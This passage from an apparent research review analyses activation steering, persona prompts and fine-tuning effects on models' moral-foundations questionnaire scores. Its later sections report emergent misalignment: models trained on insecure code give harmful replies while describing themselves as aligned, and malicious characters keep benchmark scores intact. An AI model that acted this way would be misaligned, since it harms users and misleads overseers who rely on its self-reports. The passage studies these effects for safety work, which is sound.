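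This calculation may count part of a real response as flattening, because a real response can be nonlinear, and part of it would then survive a change of sign. Half of the questionnaire's items ask how relevant a consideration is to a moral judgement, and a push towards betrayal might raise the relevance ratings for group ties as much as a push towards loyalty does. That could explain why loyalty rose by 1.0 even at −5. Care and fairness also started too close to the maximum to rise much in either run, but a ceiling wouldn't explain why they fell by about five points at −5. There is also no obvious reason why a real moral response would lower two scores by six points and raise the other three by three to six, leaving all five within a point of one another. The change common to both runs is probably mostly flattening, though some of it could be a real response.

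Yu and colleagues found nearly straight dose-response lines, which show that sign reversal can work. Their doses were symmetrical around zero, so any change common to positive and negative doses would have worsened the line's fit without altering its slope. The fit was close in almost every case, so nearly all of the target's movement reversed with the sign of the dose. They did not score the untargeted foundations, which could still have converged.

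### When flattening looks like human values

The last column of the Gemma 4 table is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the Norwegian average, which allows for how the foundations vary together in people. For just two foundations, with scores a and b standard deviations above the average and a correlation r between them, it is

d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

The Norwegian correlation between care and fairness is 0.61, so someone one standard deviation above average on both has a d² of 1.2. Someone one standard deviation above average on care and one below on fairness has a d² of 5.1, because few people have that combination.

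Steering Gemma 4 towards betrayal at −5 reduced its distance from the Norwegian profile from 5.42 to 1.87, because care and fairness fell from near the top of the scale towards the human averages. Most of that fall also happened at +5. Loyalty, which the vector should have lowered at −5, rose instead, so the smaller distance doesn't show that the model had become much more like a Norwegian. The distance is also misleading at +5, where it was 5.67, almost the same as without steering, although the binding foundations had overtaken the individualizing ones.

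Flattening can raise or lower the distance, depending on where the scores converge. The table shows the distance for a respondent who gives the same answer to every item, calculated with the full formula and the published Norwegian figures.

| Answer to every item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on each foundation | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
| d² | 43.3 | 21.3 | 7.6 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 15.7 |

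A model that always answers 5 has a smaller distance than any of the three passing models had on the normal scale without steering. Qwen3-14B's distance rose from 9.0 to 31.5 and 38.4 under the two group vectors. Flat profiles at its new levels, 8.8 and 7.0, would have distances of about 32 and 39. A warning system based on d² would therefore detect a collapse to the bottom of the scale but score a collapse to the upper middle as an improvement.

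A small distance from the average isn't typical of people. If the Norwegians' scores are roughly normally distributed, half of them have a d² above 4.4, about 37% are further from the average than the unsteered Gemma 4 was, and about 87% are further from it than Gemma 4 was at −5.

At a single dose, the gap between the two groups of foundations can't show whether the profile is flattening or becoming more human. At −5 the gap fell from 11.0 to 4.2, which is closer both to the human value of 5.7 and to the zero of a flat profile. Gemma 4 starts with an exaggerated version of the human pattern, so its scores pass through something like the human profile as they flatten, and a single dose may happen to land near that point. Measuring the gap at a series of doses would show whether it settles near the human value or keeps shrinking.

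The same caution applies to the most encouraging persona result. Andersen and Dichas told the models to answer as an adult Norwegian in a survey sample, raised in a Nordic welfare state, with a moderate moral outlook typical of the population. The distance, averaged over both scale orders, fell from 3.65 to 2.05 for Gemma 4 and from 6.26 to 2.37 for Qwen3-14B. The Qwen3-8B figures, which cover only the normal scale, fell from 11.59 to 2.69. They stress that the persona contains no scores or sample answers, and conclude that a short description was enough to bring the models closer to Norwegian opinion.

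All three distances ended close to 2.0, the distance a model would get by answering 4 to every question. The models weren't doing that, since they still passed the attention check. But the word "moderate" may have pulled their strongest answers towards the middle, and d² can't distinguish this from better knowledge of what Norwegians think. The researchers also acknowledge that they measured success on the same survey sample that had motivated the persona.

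### A vector that is too large

The simplest explanation for the flattening is that the dose was too high. The later layers of a language model rescale each activation to a standard size before they process it. If the steering vector is much longer than the original activation, what remains after rescaling is mostly the vector, which is the same for every item. When the two are perpendicular, the share of the original signal that survives is

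share = 1 / √(1 + ρ²)

where ρ is the length of αv divided by the length of the activation h. At ρ = 0.2, the largest dose in the main experiment by Yu and colleagues, 98% of the signal survives. At ρ = 1 it is 71%, and at ρ = 5 only 20%. Because ρ is squared, the loss is the same for +α and −α, which fits the convergence of Gemma 4's scores in both directions. Real models are more complicated, since later layers can amplify or suppress what the vector adds, so these percentages are only a guide.

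A coefficient of 5 does not by itself determine ρ. If, to use an invented figure, the difference between the two sentences were a fifth as long as a typical activation, multiplying it by 5 would give ρ = 1, five times the highest dose that Yu and colleagues allowed in that experiment. They measured activation sizes on 10,000 web documents and report that these differ between models by orders of magnitude. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) also warns that one fixed coefficient can be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another, and sets the dose as a fraction of each activation's length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) keeps the raw coefficient but reports the relative strength next to it. Andersen and Dichas give only the coefficient, which they chose on NorMistral-7B, so the same 5 may have been a different dose in each model.

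Earlier work gives mixed guidance on whether a coefficient of 5 is high. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method, tuned the coefficient and the layer and reports that the coefficient is typically below 15. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) mostly used multipliers of 1 and −1 and kept the range small because larger ones made the text worse. Its vectors came from answer letters, not whole sentences, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

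Past a certain steering strength, even the targeted value stops responding as intended. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 on a range of character traits. Most traits became stronger at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then weakened. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) found something similar to flattening when it tried to stop models from adopting other models' wrong answers while still letting them accept correct ones. In several tests, the measures for wrong and correct answers differed greatly only at extreme steering strengths, where both had collapsed. A difference at such strengths is poor evidence of selective control, and the same would apply to a difference between loyalty and care scores.

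### A push towards one digit

A vector could also flatten a profile by making one answer more likely on every item. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed the effect of dose in a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly. In that model, steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends on the dose, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

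new probability of token k ∝ old probability of k × exp(αMₖ)

Mₖ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely token k is in the texts that express the target than in the contrasting texts. As the steering dose α increases, most tokens become more likely and then less likely. Only the tokens with the highest Mₖ keep becoming more likely, and at very large doses they have almost all the probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked their predictions on eleven real models.

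The same formula shows how questionnaire scores might flatten. In this invented example, the probabilities of the digits 1 to 6 start at 1%, 1%, 3%, 10%, 25% and 60% for a care item, and at 5%, 10%, 25%, 30%, 20% and 10% for a loyalty item. The vector's M values for these digits are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, so it favours the digit 5.

| Dose α | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer, care item | 5.37 | 5.33 | 5.19 | 5.03 |
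| Average answer, loyalty item | 3.80 | 4.54 | 4.85 | 4.98 |

Loyalty appears to respond strongly to the dose while care declines a little, but the vector only favours the digit 5. This fits the sweep on NorMistral-7B, where only one answer remained at the highest dose. It fits Gemma 4 less well, because at a negative dose the formula favours the digits with the lowest M, here 1 and 2, so the scores should converge on a different value than at a positive dose. Gemma 4's average scores were similar at both doses, 29.0 at +5 and 27.3 at −5. Loss of the item's signal therefore seems a better explanation for that model, perhaps combined with a tendency to answer 4 or 5 when the signal is weak.

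Direct evidence shows that steering vectors can act on answer labels. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about social norms in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters meant. With the original labels, the vectors raised the target answer's score relative to its alternative by 4.63 on a log-probability scale. After relabelling, the letter that used to stand for the target still gained 3.00 to 4.13, while the score for the target's meaning changed by between −0.97 and 2.18.

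The result had exceptions. Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the label in some of the tests, and so did the models as a group on a different set of moral judgements. Replacing the letters with the digits 1 to 3 also weakened the effect, and it shrank by 98% when Gao and colleagues recorded the activations before the answer options appeared. The Norwegian sentence pairs contained no answer options, so the loyalty vector is unlikely to have picked up a particular digit in this way, but it could still push a model towards one by accident if it was large enough.

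Andersen and Dichas did not reverse the answer scale during steering, but doing so would help show whether Gemma 4 is following the answer labels or drifting towards the digits 4 and 5 whatever they mean. If it is drifting towards the digits, its average answer of 4.7 would convert to 2.3 on the reversed scale, and every foundation would score about 14 instead of 28. If the scores stayed near 28, the model would still be following the labels.

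### One pair, one layer, every token

The researchers suggest that using a single sentence pair is a plausible cause of the collapse. Two sentences can differ in length, vocabulary and emotional tone as well as moral content. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise from these other differences, and report that the original one-pair method did not work consistently across behaviours. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses 250 pairs by default, and at least 15 in its test of how quickly vectors stabilise. Andersen and Dichas wrote their own pairs and had not checked that the two sentences matched in sentiment. The loyalty pair contrasts devotion to one's family with cheerful treachery, so its vector may be partly a direction from bad to good.

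Averaging over more pairs won't remove a difference that all of them share. If every pair contrasted a statement with its negation, the average would still include the negation. This may affect the two group vectors, which both pushed Qwen3-14B to the bottom of the scale.

The choice of layer is another weakness. Andersen and Dichas used layer 15 throughout, which is 36% to 54% of the way through their models. Middle layers are a reasonable first choice, but Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer before settling on one. Yu and colleagues did the same, and their choices included layer 3 in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and layer 31, near the output, in the base version of Mistral-7B.

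The studies also differ in where they add the vector, a choice that receives less attention than the dose. Yu and colleagues added it only at the last token before the answer, Panickssery and colleagues only at the tokens after the user's prompt, and Turner and colleagues only at some positions. The Norwegian experiment added it at every token, including those in the question, which gave it more chances to blur the difference between an item about cruelty and one about patriotism before the model began to answer.

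Andersen and Dichas ran each condition once, but their scoring involves no sampling, so exact repeats would add nothing. The study lacks comparisons with other loyalty sentences, lower doses and random vectors of the same length. If a random vector flattened Gemma 4's profile just as much, the flattening would not be specific to loyalty. The loyalty sentences would be the more likely cause if a random vector left the profile intact.

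## What personas and harmful fine-tuning do to the whole profile

Untargeted values can also shift because the model is role-playing. The Norwegian persona prompts shifted whole groups of foundations at once, far more cleanly than the steering vectors did. To distinguish successful role-play from breakdown, researchers need to know how much a working model's answers differ between personas and how much they vary when it repeats the same persona.

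### Spread between characters and repeatability within one

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) measured both quantities in 15 models. Each model answered the MFQ-30 as each of 100 characters, using short descriptions from an existing collection that included a shy writer, a retired historian and an iOS developer. The models saw one item at a time and answered each item ten times per character, giving 30,000 answers per model. Answers in this English version run from 0 to 5, and a foundation's score is the average of its six items.

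Let μ be the average of the ten answers a model gives to one item as one character, and let σ be their standard deviation. Costa and colleagues call the spread between characters moral susceptibility:

S = average over items of (standard deviation of μ across characters)

They call repeatability within a character moral robustness:

R = 1 / (average of σ over all characters and items)

An R of 10 means that repeated answers typically vary by about 0.1 points, and an R of 2.5 means they vary by about 0.4 points. Because R is the inverse of this variation, a small increase in variation can make R fall sharply if the model was very steady to begin with.

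S ranged only from 0.66 to 1.04 across the models, while R ranged from about 3.3 (DeepSeek V3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast) to 108 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). Model family accounted for 96% of the variation in R on a logarithmic scale. Costa and colleagues conclude that post-training mostly determines repeatability (R) and that pre-training mostly determines the spread between characters (S). The conclusion about spread is less secure, because family still accounted for 54% of the variation in S and a test with 15 models in six families could easily miss a real effect.

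They sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the most likely answer even likelier. If a model gives the answer 4 a probability of 60% and the answer 5 a probability of 40% at the normal temperature of 1, it gives 4 a probability of about 98% at 0.1. At this setting, R therefore falls mainly when two or more answers are almost tied, and values of R from different temperatures aren't comparable.

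### Characters who move several foundations at once

Costa and colleagues picked out three characters who changed the profile in very different ways: a traditionalist who thinks people should celebrate Christmas only in December, a hardcore fan of the Istanbul football club Galatasaray, and a statistician wary of misreading a certain kind of data analysis. The table gives their scores, averaged across models.

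| Character | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| Christmas traditionalist | 4.20 | 3.61 | 3.96 | 4.58 | 4.40 |
| Galatasaray fan | 4.12 | 4.66 | 4.74 | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Sceptical statistician | 2.91 | 3.51 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.02 |

The football fan persona comes closest here to a loyalty intervention. It raised loyalty by 2.2 points, purity by 1.1 and authority by 0.6, and left care unchanged. A persona can therefore raise loyalty strongly without changing care, so the fall in Gemma 4's care score under the loyalty vector looks more like a fault of the vector.

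The statistician persona lowered all five foundation scores by between 0.9 and 1.2 points. A cautious person who avoids strong answers might score this way, but on a chart of scores before and after an intervention, such an even drop would also look like a measurement fault. The traditionalist persona has a flatter profile than the models have without a character, with a gap of 1.0 points between the highest and lowest foundations instead of 2.5. A model that plays its character faithfully can therefore show both a shared shift and something close to flattening. A researcher who knows that a prompt has assigned a character can allow for this, but fine-tuning may give a model a new character that nobody described.

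### Training on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers on topics unrelated to coding, which they called emergent misalignment. According to the persona selection model, which Anthropic set out in 2026, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects a helpful assistant from among them. On this view, emergent misalignment occurs because training on insecure code shifts the selection towards malicious or sarcastic characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that the model also gets worse at simulating characters, keeping them distinct and keeping each one consistent. They call this persona-model collapse.

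To test the idea, they trained two copies each of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, one on insecure code and the other on a matched set of secure code. The secure copy shows what fine-tuning on code does without harmful content. Each copy then answered the 30 items as the same 100 characters, ten times each, at temperature 0.1.

| Model | S, original | S, secure code | S, insecure code | R, original | R, secure code | R, insecure code |
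|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.72 | 1.68 | 9.75 | 5.56 | 3.05 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 1.13 | 14.48 | 6.70 | 4.88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.44 | 20.75 | 4.68 | 2.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 4.08 | 2.63 | 2.66 |

After training on insecure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered nearly every open question with code, so a judge could score only 18 of its 240 replies. Its S and R changed about as much with secure code as with insecure code. Costa and Vicente attribute this to a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. In the other three models, insecure code raised S by an average of 70%, while secure code lowered it slightly. R fell by about 75% with insecure code and about 60% with secure code, so most of the loss of repeatability also occurred in the harmless control.

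Both numbers are hard to interpret without comparing them to those of ordinary models. The insecure GPT-4o has a repeatability (R) of 3.05, close to the 3.3 of an unmodified Grok 4, and the insecure GPT-4.1 is more repeatable than an unmodified Llama 4 Maverick. Low repeatability is a warning sign only if the same model was more repeatable before. The spread (S) is more unusual. The highest S in the earlier survey of 15 models was 1.04, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B both ended far above that, while GPT-4.1 ended at 1.13, which is too close to be clearly different.

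### Polarised answers

Polarisation, where answers crowd at the two ends of the scale, could produce much of the change in GPT-4o because it affects both main measures. If a model answers 3 half the time and 4 half the time, its answers have a standard deviation of 0.5. If it splits evenly between 0 and 5, the standard deviation is 2.5, although its answers are no less predictable. Differences between characters grow in the same way, so more extreme answers raise S and lower R even if nothing else has gone wrong.

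Dividing the noise within a character by the spread between characters removes most of this effect. The ratio is 1 / (R × S), and a higher value means noise hides more of the difference between characters. These percentages come from the published values in the previous table.

| Model | Original | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 23% | 18% |
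| Qwen3-235B | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31% | 45% | 43% |

Fine-tuning on either secure or insecure code made characters harder to tell apart from noise, but the effect was larger for insecure code only in Qwen3-235B. In GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the extra loss of repeatability after insecure-code training may just reflect more extreme answers. This weakens the claim that a persona description anchors the model's answers less well after that training, but it does not explain the rise in S, since secure code did not produce one.

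A rise in S can't come from noise either. Averaging over ten answers reduces GPT-4o's typical noise from 0.33 points to about 0.10, which is small compared with a spread of 1.68. The insecure model's answers differ consistently from character to character. S would also be 1.68 if, on every item, 87% of the characters answered 5 and the other 13% answered 0.

But S doesn't depend on which character gave which answer. Swapping the Christmas traditionalist's answers with the statistician's leaves S unchanged. A model that exaggerates every character and one that mixes the characters up could therefore have the same S. Costa and Vicente treat a value outside the normal range as a sign of dysregulation. That is reasonable as a warning, but exaggeration would also put S outside the range. To tell the two apart, one could check whether each character's scores in the fine-tuned model still correlate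 with the same character's scores in the original.

Polarised answers alone are weak evidence of breakdown, because models with no harmful training also give them when they play assigned characters faithfully. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire as 1,144 characters, each with 26 attributes, including a low, neutral or high level of each personality trait. They measured fidelity as the rank correlation between the assigned level and the score, and polarisation as Cohen's d, the difference between the mean scores of the high and low characters divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Psychologists call a d of 2 huge. Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had a d above 6, and Qwen3-32B reached 13.7.

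Xiao and colleagues also use the phrase "persona collapse", but they mean that characters who ought to differ give similar answers, which is close to the opposite of a high S. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, gave the middle answer 83.7% of the time on the personality questionnaire, yet used a wider range of answers on moral scenarios than any other model in the study. A model's loss of variety on one questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to how it answers another.

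More extreme answers don't always mean a wider spread. Fine-tuning on secure code lowered GPT-4o's spread across characters from 0.66 to 0.30 on care and from 0.64 to 0.26 on fairness, while its scores on both when it played no character rose closer to the maximum. Its characters probably came to agree on the top answer for those two foundations. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the spread on care was 1.70, so the characters disagreed strongly about cruelty and suffering. The number of extreme answers could rise in both cases, so it isn't enough to distinguish them.

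Costa and Vicente also measure how evenly S is spread across the five foundations, by dividing the standard deviation of the five values by their mean. This ratio averages 0.19 after fine-tuning on insecure code and 0.51 after secure code. They interpret the low ratio after insecure code as a sign that the whole profile is pushed towards one degraded state. But the ratio is about 0.23 for the original models, so the values were already fairly even before fine-tuning, and it was mainly secure code that made them uneven.

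### The profile without a character

The fine-tuned models also answered the questionnaire with no character assigned. The table gives the results for GPT-4o. The last row comes from a separate test in which the original model played eight toxic characters.

| GPT-4o | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.42 | 4.28 | 2.38 | 2.35 | 1.83 |
| Secure code | 4.68 | 4.85 | 2.55 | 2.43 | 1.33 |
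| Insecure code | 4.20 | 5.00 | 4.67 | 5.00 | 4.52 |
| Original, as toxic characters (average) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 3.77 | 4.22 | 3.17 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code raised the three foundation scores that had been low and left care and fairness near the top of the scale. The gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 2.6 points to 0.8 in GPT-4o, from 3.6 to 1.2 in GPT-4.1 and from 3.5 to 0.3 in DeepSeek-V3.1. Qwen3-235B's scores changed in the same direction, but its purity score rose only to 3.45, well below the maximum.

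Care moved by no more than 0.35 points in any of the four models, so anyone monitoring only Care would have seen nothing unusual in models that had begun to give harmful advice. Care was a more sensitive warning sign in Gemma 4, whose scores converged on the upper middle of the scale under the loyalty vector. The insecure models' scores converged near the ceiling, so only the foundations that started low moved enough to reveal the change.

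A habit of choosing high numbers could explain most of this table, including the rise in GPT-4o's average across the five foundations from 3.1 to 4.7. It couldn't explain Gemma 4, whose overall average hardly changed. Nor would it explain the role-play results, because the spread among characters grew, and it would have shrunk if they had all given high numbers. Perhaps the insecure model tends to give extreme answers in general, and chooses agreement when no character suggests otherwise. Reversing the answer scale would show whether it tends to choose agreement or just large digits.

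### Checks for general damage

Training on insecure code might also have damaged the models more generally. Costa and Vicente had a judge model rate the coherence of each copy's replies to eight open questions, from 0 to 100. After this training, GPT-4o still scored 95.8, but GPT-4.1 scored 80.1, Qwen3-235B 51.2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 only 7.4. Qwen3-235B scored even lower, 45.6, after training on secure code, so its loss of coherence doesn't depend on the harmful content.

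Costa and Vicente asked the models to answer the questionnaire with a single token, and repeated each request until the answer was a digit from 0 to 5. Failed attempts were negligible in every copy except the insecure GPT-4o, which averaged about 0.54 failures per usable answer. This matters a little because GPT-4o also had the most striking results, and repeating a request discards the occasions when the model would have written something else. Rescaling the digit probabilities in the Norwegian experiment had much the same effect.

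GPT-4o's high coherence score is evidence against general damage in that model, though the other three may have suffered some. The score can't be used to distinguish collapse from a change of character, because a model with a malicious character and intact abilities would also write clearly. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) produced such models in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* by training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on replies to ordinary questions about health, careers or cars, written in the voice of an evil character. The models then behaved maliciously well outside the topics they had trained on, while their scores on the knowledge test MMLU stayed almost the same. Training on merely incorrect advice, which had made earlier models misaligned, produced almost no malice here but did lower MMLU scores. An unchanged MMLU score after harmful training is therefore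 what we would expect if the model had acquired a malicious character.

### Has the model adopted a darker character?

Costa and Vicente used the eight toxic characters to test that reading. GPT-5.4 wrote the descriptions, which include a gossip columnist who enjoys humiliating people, a corrupt gang enforcer and a preacher obsessed with impurity. When the original models played these characters, their authority and loyalty scores rose in most cases, but their care and fairness scores fell to around 1 or below on average. No character scored near the maximum on all five foundations. If insecure code had simply turned GPT-4o into a villain of this kind, its care score should have dropped by more than three points, but it fell by 0.2.

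This is good evidence against an openly cruel character, but Costa and Vicente acknowledge that it does not cover every dark character. A manipulative one, for instance, might claim to care deeply about suffering. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) provide some support for this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data, then asked each copy whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or one of a misaligned system.

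The copies trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and extreme sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. The copies trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned one every time, although they gave at least one harmful reply in ten attempts to between 65% and 97% of the test questions. The insecure-code copy picked out its own harmless replies 97% of the time but its own harmful replies only 14% of the time. Weckauff and colleagues call this pattern an inverted persona. The data Costa and Vicente used therefore appears to be the kind that makes a model act badly while describing itself as good, which would be consistent with a high care score.

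Posing as a good assistant would explain the insecure models' care scores better than their purity scores. A model doing this would presumably copy the good assistant's profile, which has low scores for purity and authority, but the insecure models no longer match that profile. They can also be compared with characters who aren't toxic. The Christmas traditionalist averaged 4.20 on care, 3.96 on loyalty and 4.58 on authority across the 15 models in the earlier survey, close to the insecure GPT-4.1's 4.17, 4.00 and 4.73. The traditionalist scored higher on purity (4.40 against 3.83) and much lower on fairness (3.61 against 5.00). So a coherent character can score high on almost every value, and a zealous moraliser might match the insecure models better than any of the eight toxic characters. That would not explain why such a moraliser gives harmful advice, but it does mean that high scores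 on almost every value don't by themselves show that a model lacks a coherent character.

Evidence from inside the models suggests that a change of character is at least part of the explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four models before and after harmful training by splitting their activations into sparse features. The training strengthened features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those linked to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned replies up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models nearly to their original rates of misalignment.

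Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model read the same replies twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Since the replies were identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The sets of directions found this way for four unrelated subjects overlapped. Removing these directions from the activations throughout harmful training cut misaligned replies from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its replies misaligned, and the rate rose with the strength of the addition.

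Costa and Vicente respond that a toxic feature might also become active when a damaged model produces uniformly dark replies with no coherent character behind them. That is possible, but hard to reconcile with the repairs. If training had eroded the distinctions between characters, adjusting a single feature should not restore normal behaviour, whereas it might well do so if training had only pushed the model towards the wrong character. Nadaf's result is less clear on this point, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the intervention may have blocked the harmful learning as a whole. Neither experiment measured whether the repaired models could play a hundred characters consistently, so some damage of the kind Costa and Vicente describe could have remained.

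The number of internal dimensions along which characters differ bears on the question more directly. Researchers can record a model's activations under many persona prompts, find the variances λ along the main directions of difference, and calculate the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

The ratio is 10 if characters differ equally along ten directions, and close to 1 if nearly all the difference lies along one. Costa and Vicente expect collapse to make the internal states for different characters more alike. A falling ratio would fit that, but it would also fit a model that represents every character mainly by how much of one dark trait the character has. Total variance helps distinguish these cases, because it should shrink if characters are merging but need not if one trait has come to dominate.

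### Inverted foundations after wrong trivia

Harmful training does not always push a profile towards the ceiling. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 insecure coding tasks. They gave the models the MFQ-2 and rescaled the scores so that −0.5 means full endorsement of a foundation and +0.5 means full endorsement of its opposite, such as harm instead of care.

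| GPT-4.1, full size | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.50 | 0.23 | −0.34 | −0.11 | −0.31 | 0.23 |
| Wrong trivia | 0.25 | −0.33 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.24 | −0.23 |
| Insecure code | −0.47 | −0.44 | −0.42 | −0.46 | −0.41 | −0.29 |

In the insecure-code row, the model endorsed all six foundations, which confirms the saturated profile with a different questionnaire and research group. In the wrong-trivia row, all six scores changed sign from the original, and the two rows correlate at −0.96. The model rejected care, loyalty and authority, and it endorsed equality and purity.

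The profile kept its structure when it inverted, so it wasn't flattened. A villain persona doesn't fit well either, because most of Costa and Vicente's toxic characters valued authority and loyalty highly. A simpler explanation is that a model trained to answer trivia wrongly learned to give the opposite of its usual answer, and did the same on the questionnaire. To do that, it still needs access to its original answers. In that case, its questionnaire answers would have changed but its values would not. However, the same models also gave harmful replies, and mostly chose harmful options when Vaugrante and colleagues asked about their intentions.

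Vaugrante and colleagues describe a general pattern of inversion, but the two smaller models' profiles mainly flattened. After fine-tuning on wrong trivia, GPT-4.1 mini scored between 0.05 and 0.11 on all six foundations, just above the midpoint, having ranged from −0.50 to 0.10 before. GPT-4.1 nano also became flatter, with scores from 0.04 to 0.19. Averaging the three sizes makes one inverted profile and two flattened ones look like a milder inversion, so researchers who want to detect breakdown have to examine each model's profile separately.

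Vaugrante and colleagues then retrained the misaligned models on correct trivia or secure code. In the full-size trivia model, care returned to −0.50, loyalty to −0.15 and authority to −0.35, all close to their original values. The insecure-code model also recovered much of its original profile. Equality went from −0.44 to 0.12 and purity from −0.29 to 0.08, while care stayed at −0.50. Secure coding tasks contain no information about how to rate purity, so the original profile must have survived somewhere in the weights while the model's answers clustered towards one end of the scale.

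## Whether values give way before text quality and benchmark scores do

A change in a model's value profile is an early warning only if it appears at a lower steering strength than the signs of damage that researchers already check. Common checks include coherence scores, perplexity, the knowledge test MMLU, and IFEval, which tests whether replies follow instructions. These measures worsen at different steering strengths, so a values questionnaire could easily show a change before one of them worsens and still be too late to be useful because another already has.

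### Stable benchmarks and collapsing text

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, compared all four. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a character who expects every effort to fail. They built each vector by contrasting five prompts that demanded the persona with five that ruled it out. At each steering strength, the model answered 20 new questions under each of the ten prompts. GPT-4.1-mini scored the 200 replies from 0 to 100 for the persona and for coherence, and the researchers repeated the procedure five times.

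Steering in either direction lowered coherence, but steering towards the persona lowered it sooner and more steeply. MMLU scores hardly changed, staying within 0.5% of their starting value for every persona except hallucination, even at doses where the text had become incoherent. IFEval scores declined modestly, and only at higher doses than coherence did. Perplexity followed coherence more closely in Llama than in Qwen, where it worsened about equally in both directions.

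Some of the sample replies show the collapse in detail. In the table, the humorous replies answer a question about recycling, and the defeatist replies answer one about a missed deadline. The prompt already asked for the persona, so the scores at dose 0 show the effect of prompting alone.

| Dose | Humour | Coherence of the humorous reply | Defeatism | Coherence of the defeatist reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
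| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

A good score on the target trait is no evidence that the model is still working. At a dose of 2.5, the humorous reply consists largely of the word "like", yet the judge gave it more than half marks for humour. The defeatist replies scored higher on the target trait at every step, while their coherence fell by more than half.

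MMLU scores probably stayed stable because steering had little chance to disrupt the answers. Izawa and colleagues added the vector only to the tokens of the reply, so the model read each exam question undisturbed, and its reply could be as short as one letter. Errors have more time to build up in a long reply. If each token had a 0.5% chance (an invented figure) of permanently derailing the text, a one-token answer would stay intact 99.5% of the time and a 300-token reply only 22% of the time.

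Perplexity has a different weakness. Repetition is easy to predict, so a reply stuck in a loop can score well. Suppose the first 20 tokens of a reply each had a probability of 5%, and the model then repeated itself for 180 tokens with a probability of 90% each. The perplexity would be about 1.5, which is lower (better) than the 2.5 of sensible text whose tokens typically have a probability of 40%. This is a good reason to combine perplexity with a separate limit on repetition, as Ong and colleagues did when choosing their range of clean doses.

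Coherence scores have faults too. Three people compared pairs of replies and agreed with the judge 91.7% of the time, but each pair set a reply scored above 80 against one scored between 10 and 30. Agreement on such easy comparisons doesn't show that the judge can detect the beginning of a decline. Izawa and colleagues also noticed that low-scoring replies were often in capital letters with no line breaks, especially for the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas, so the judge may partly have marked down an excited style. The instructions reserved full marks for replies without hallucinations, so a vector meant to cause hallucination lowers the coherence score when it works as intended.

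### Steering three attention heads

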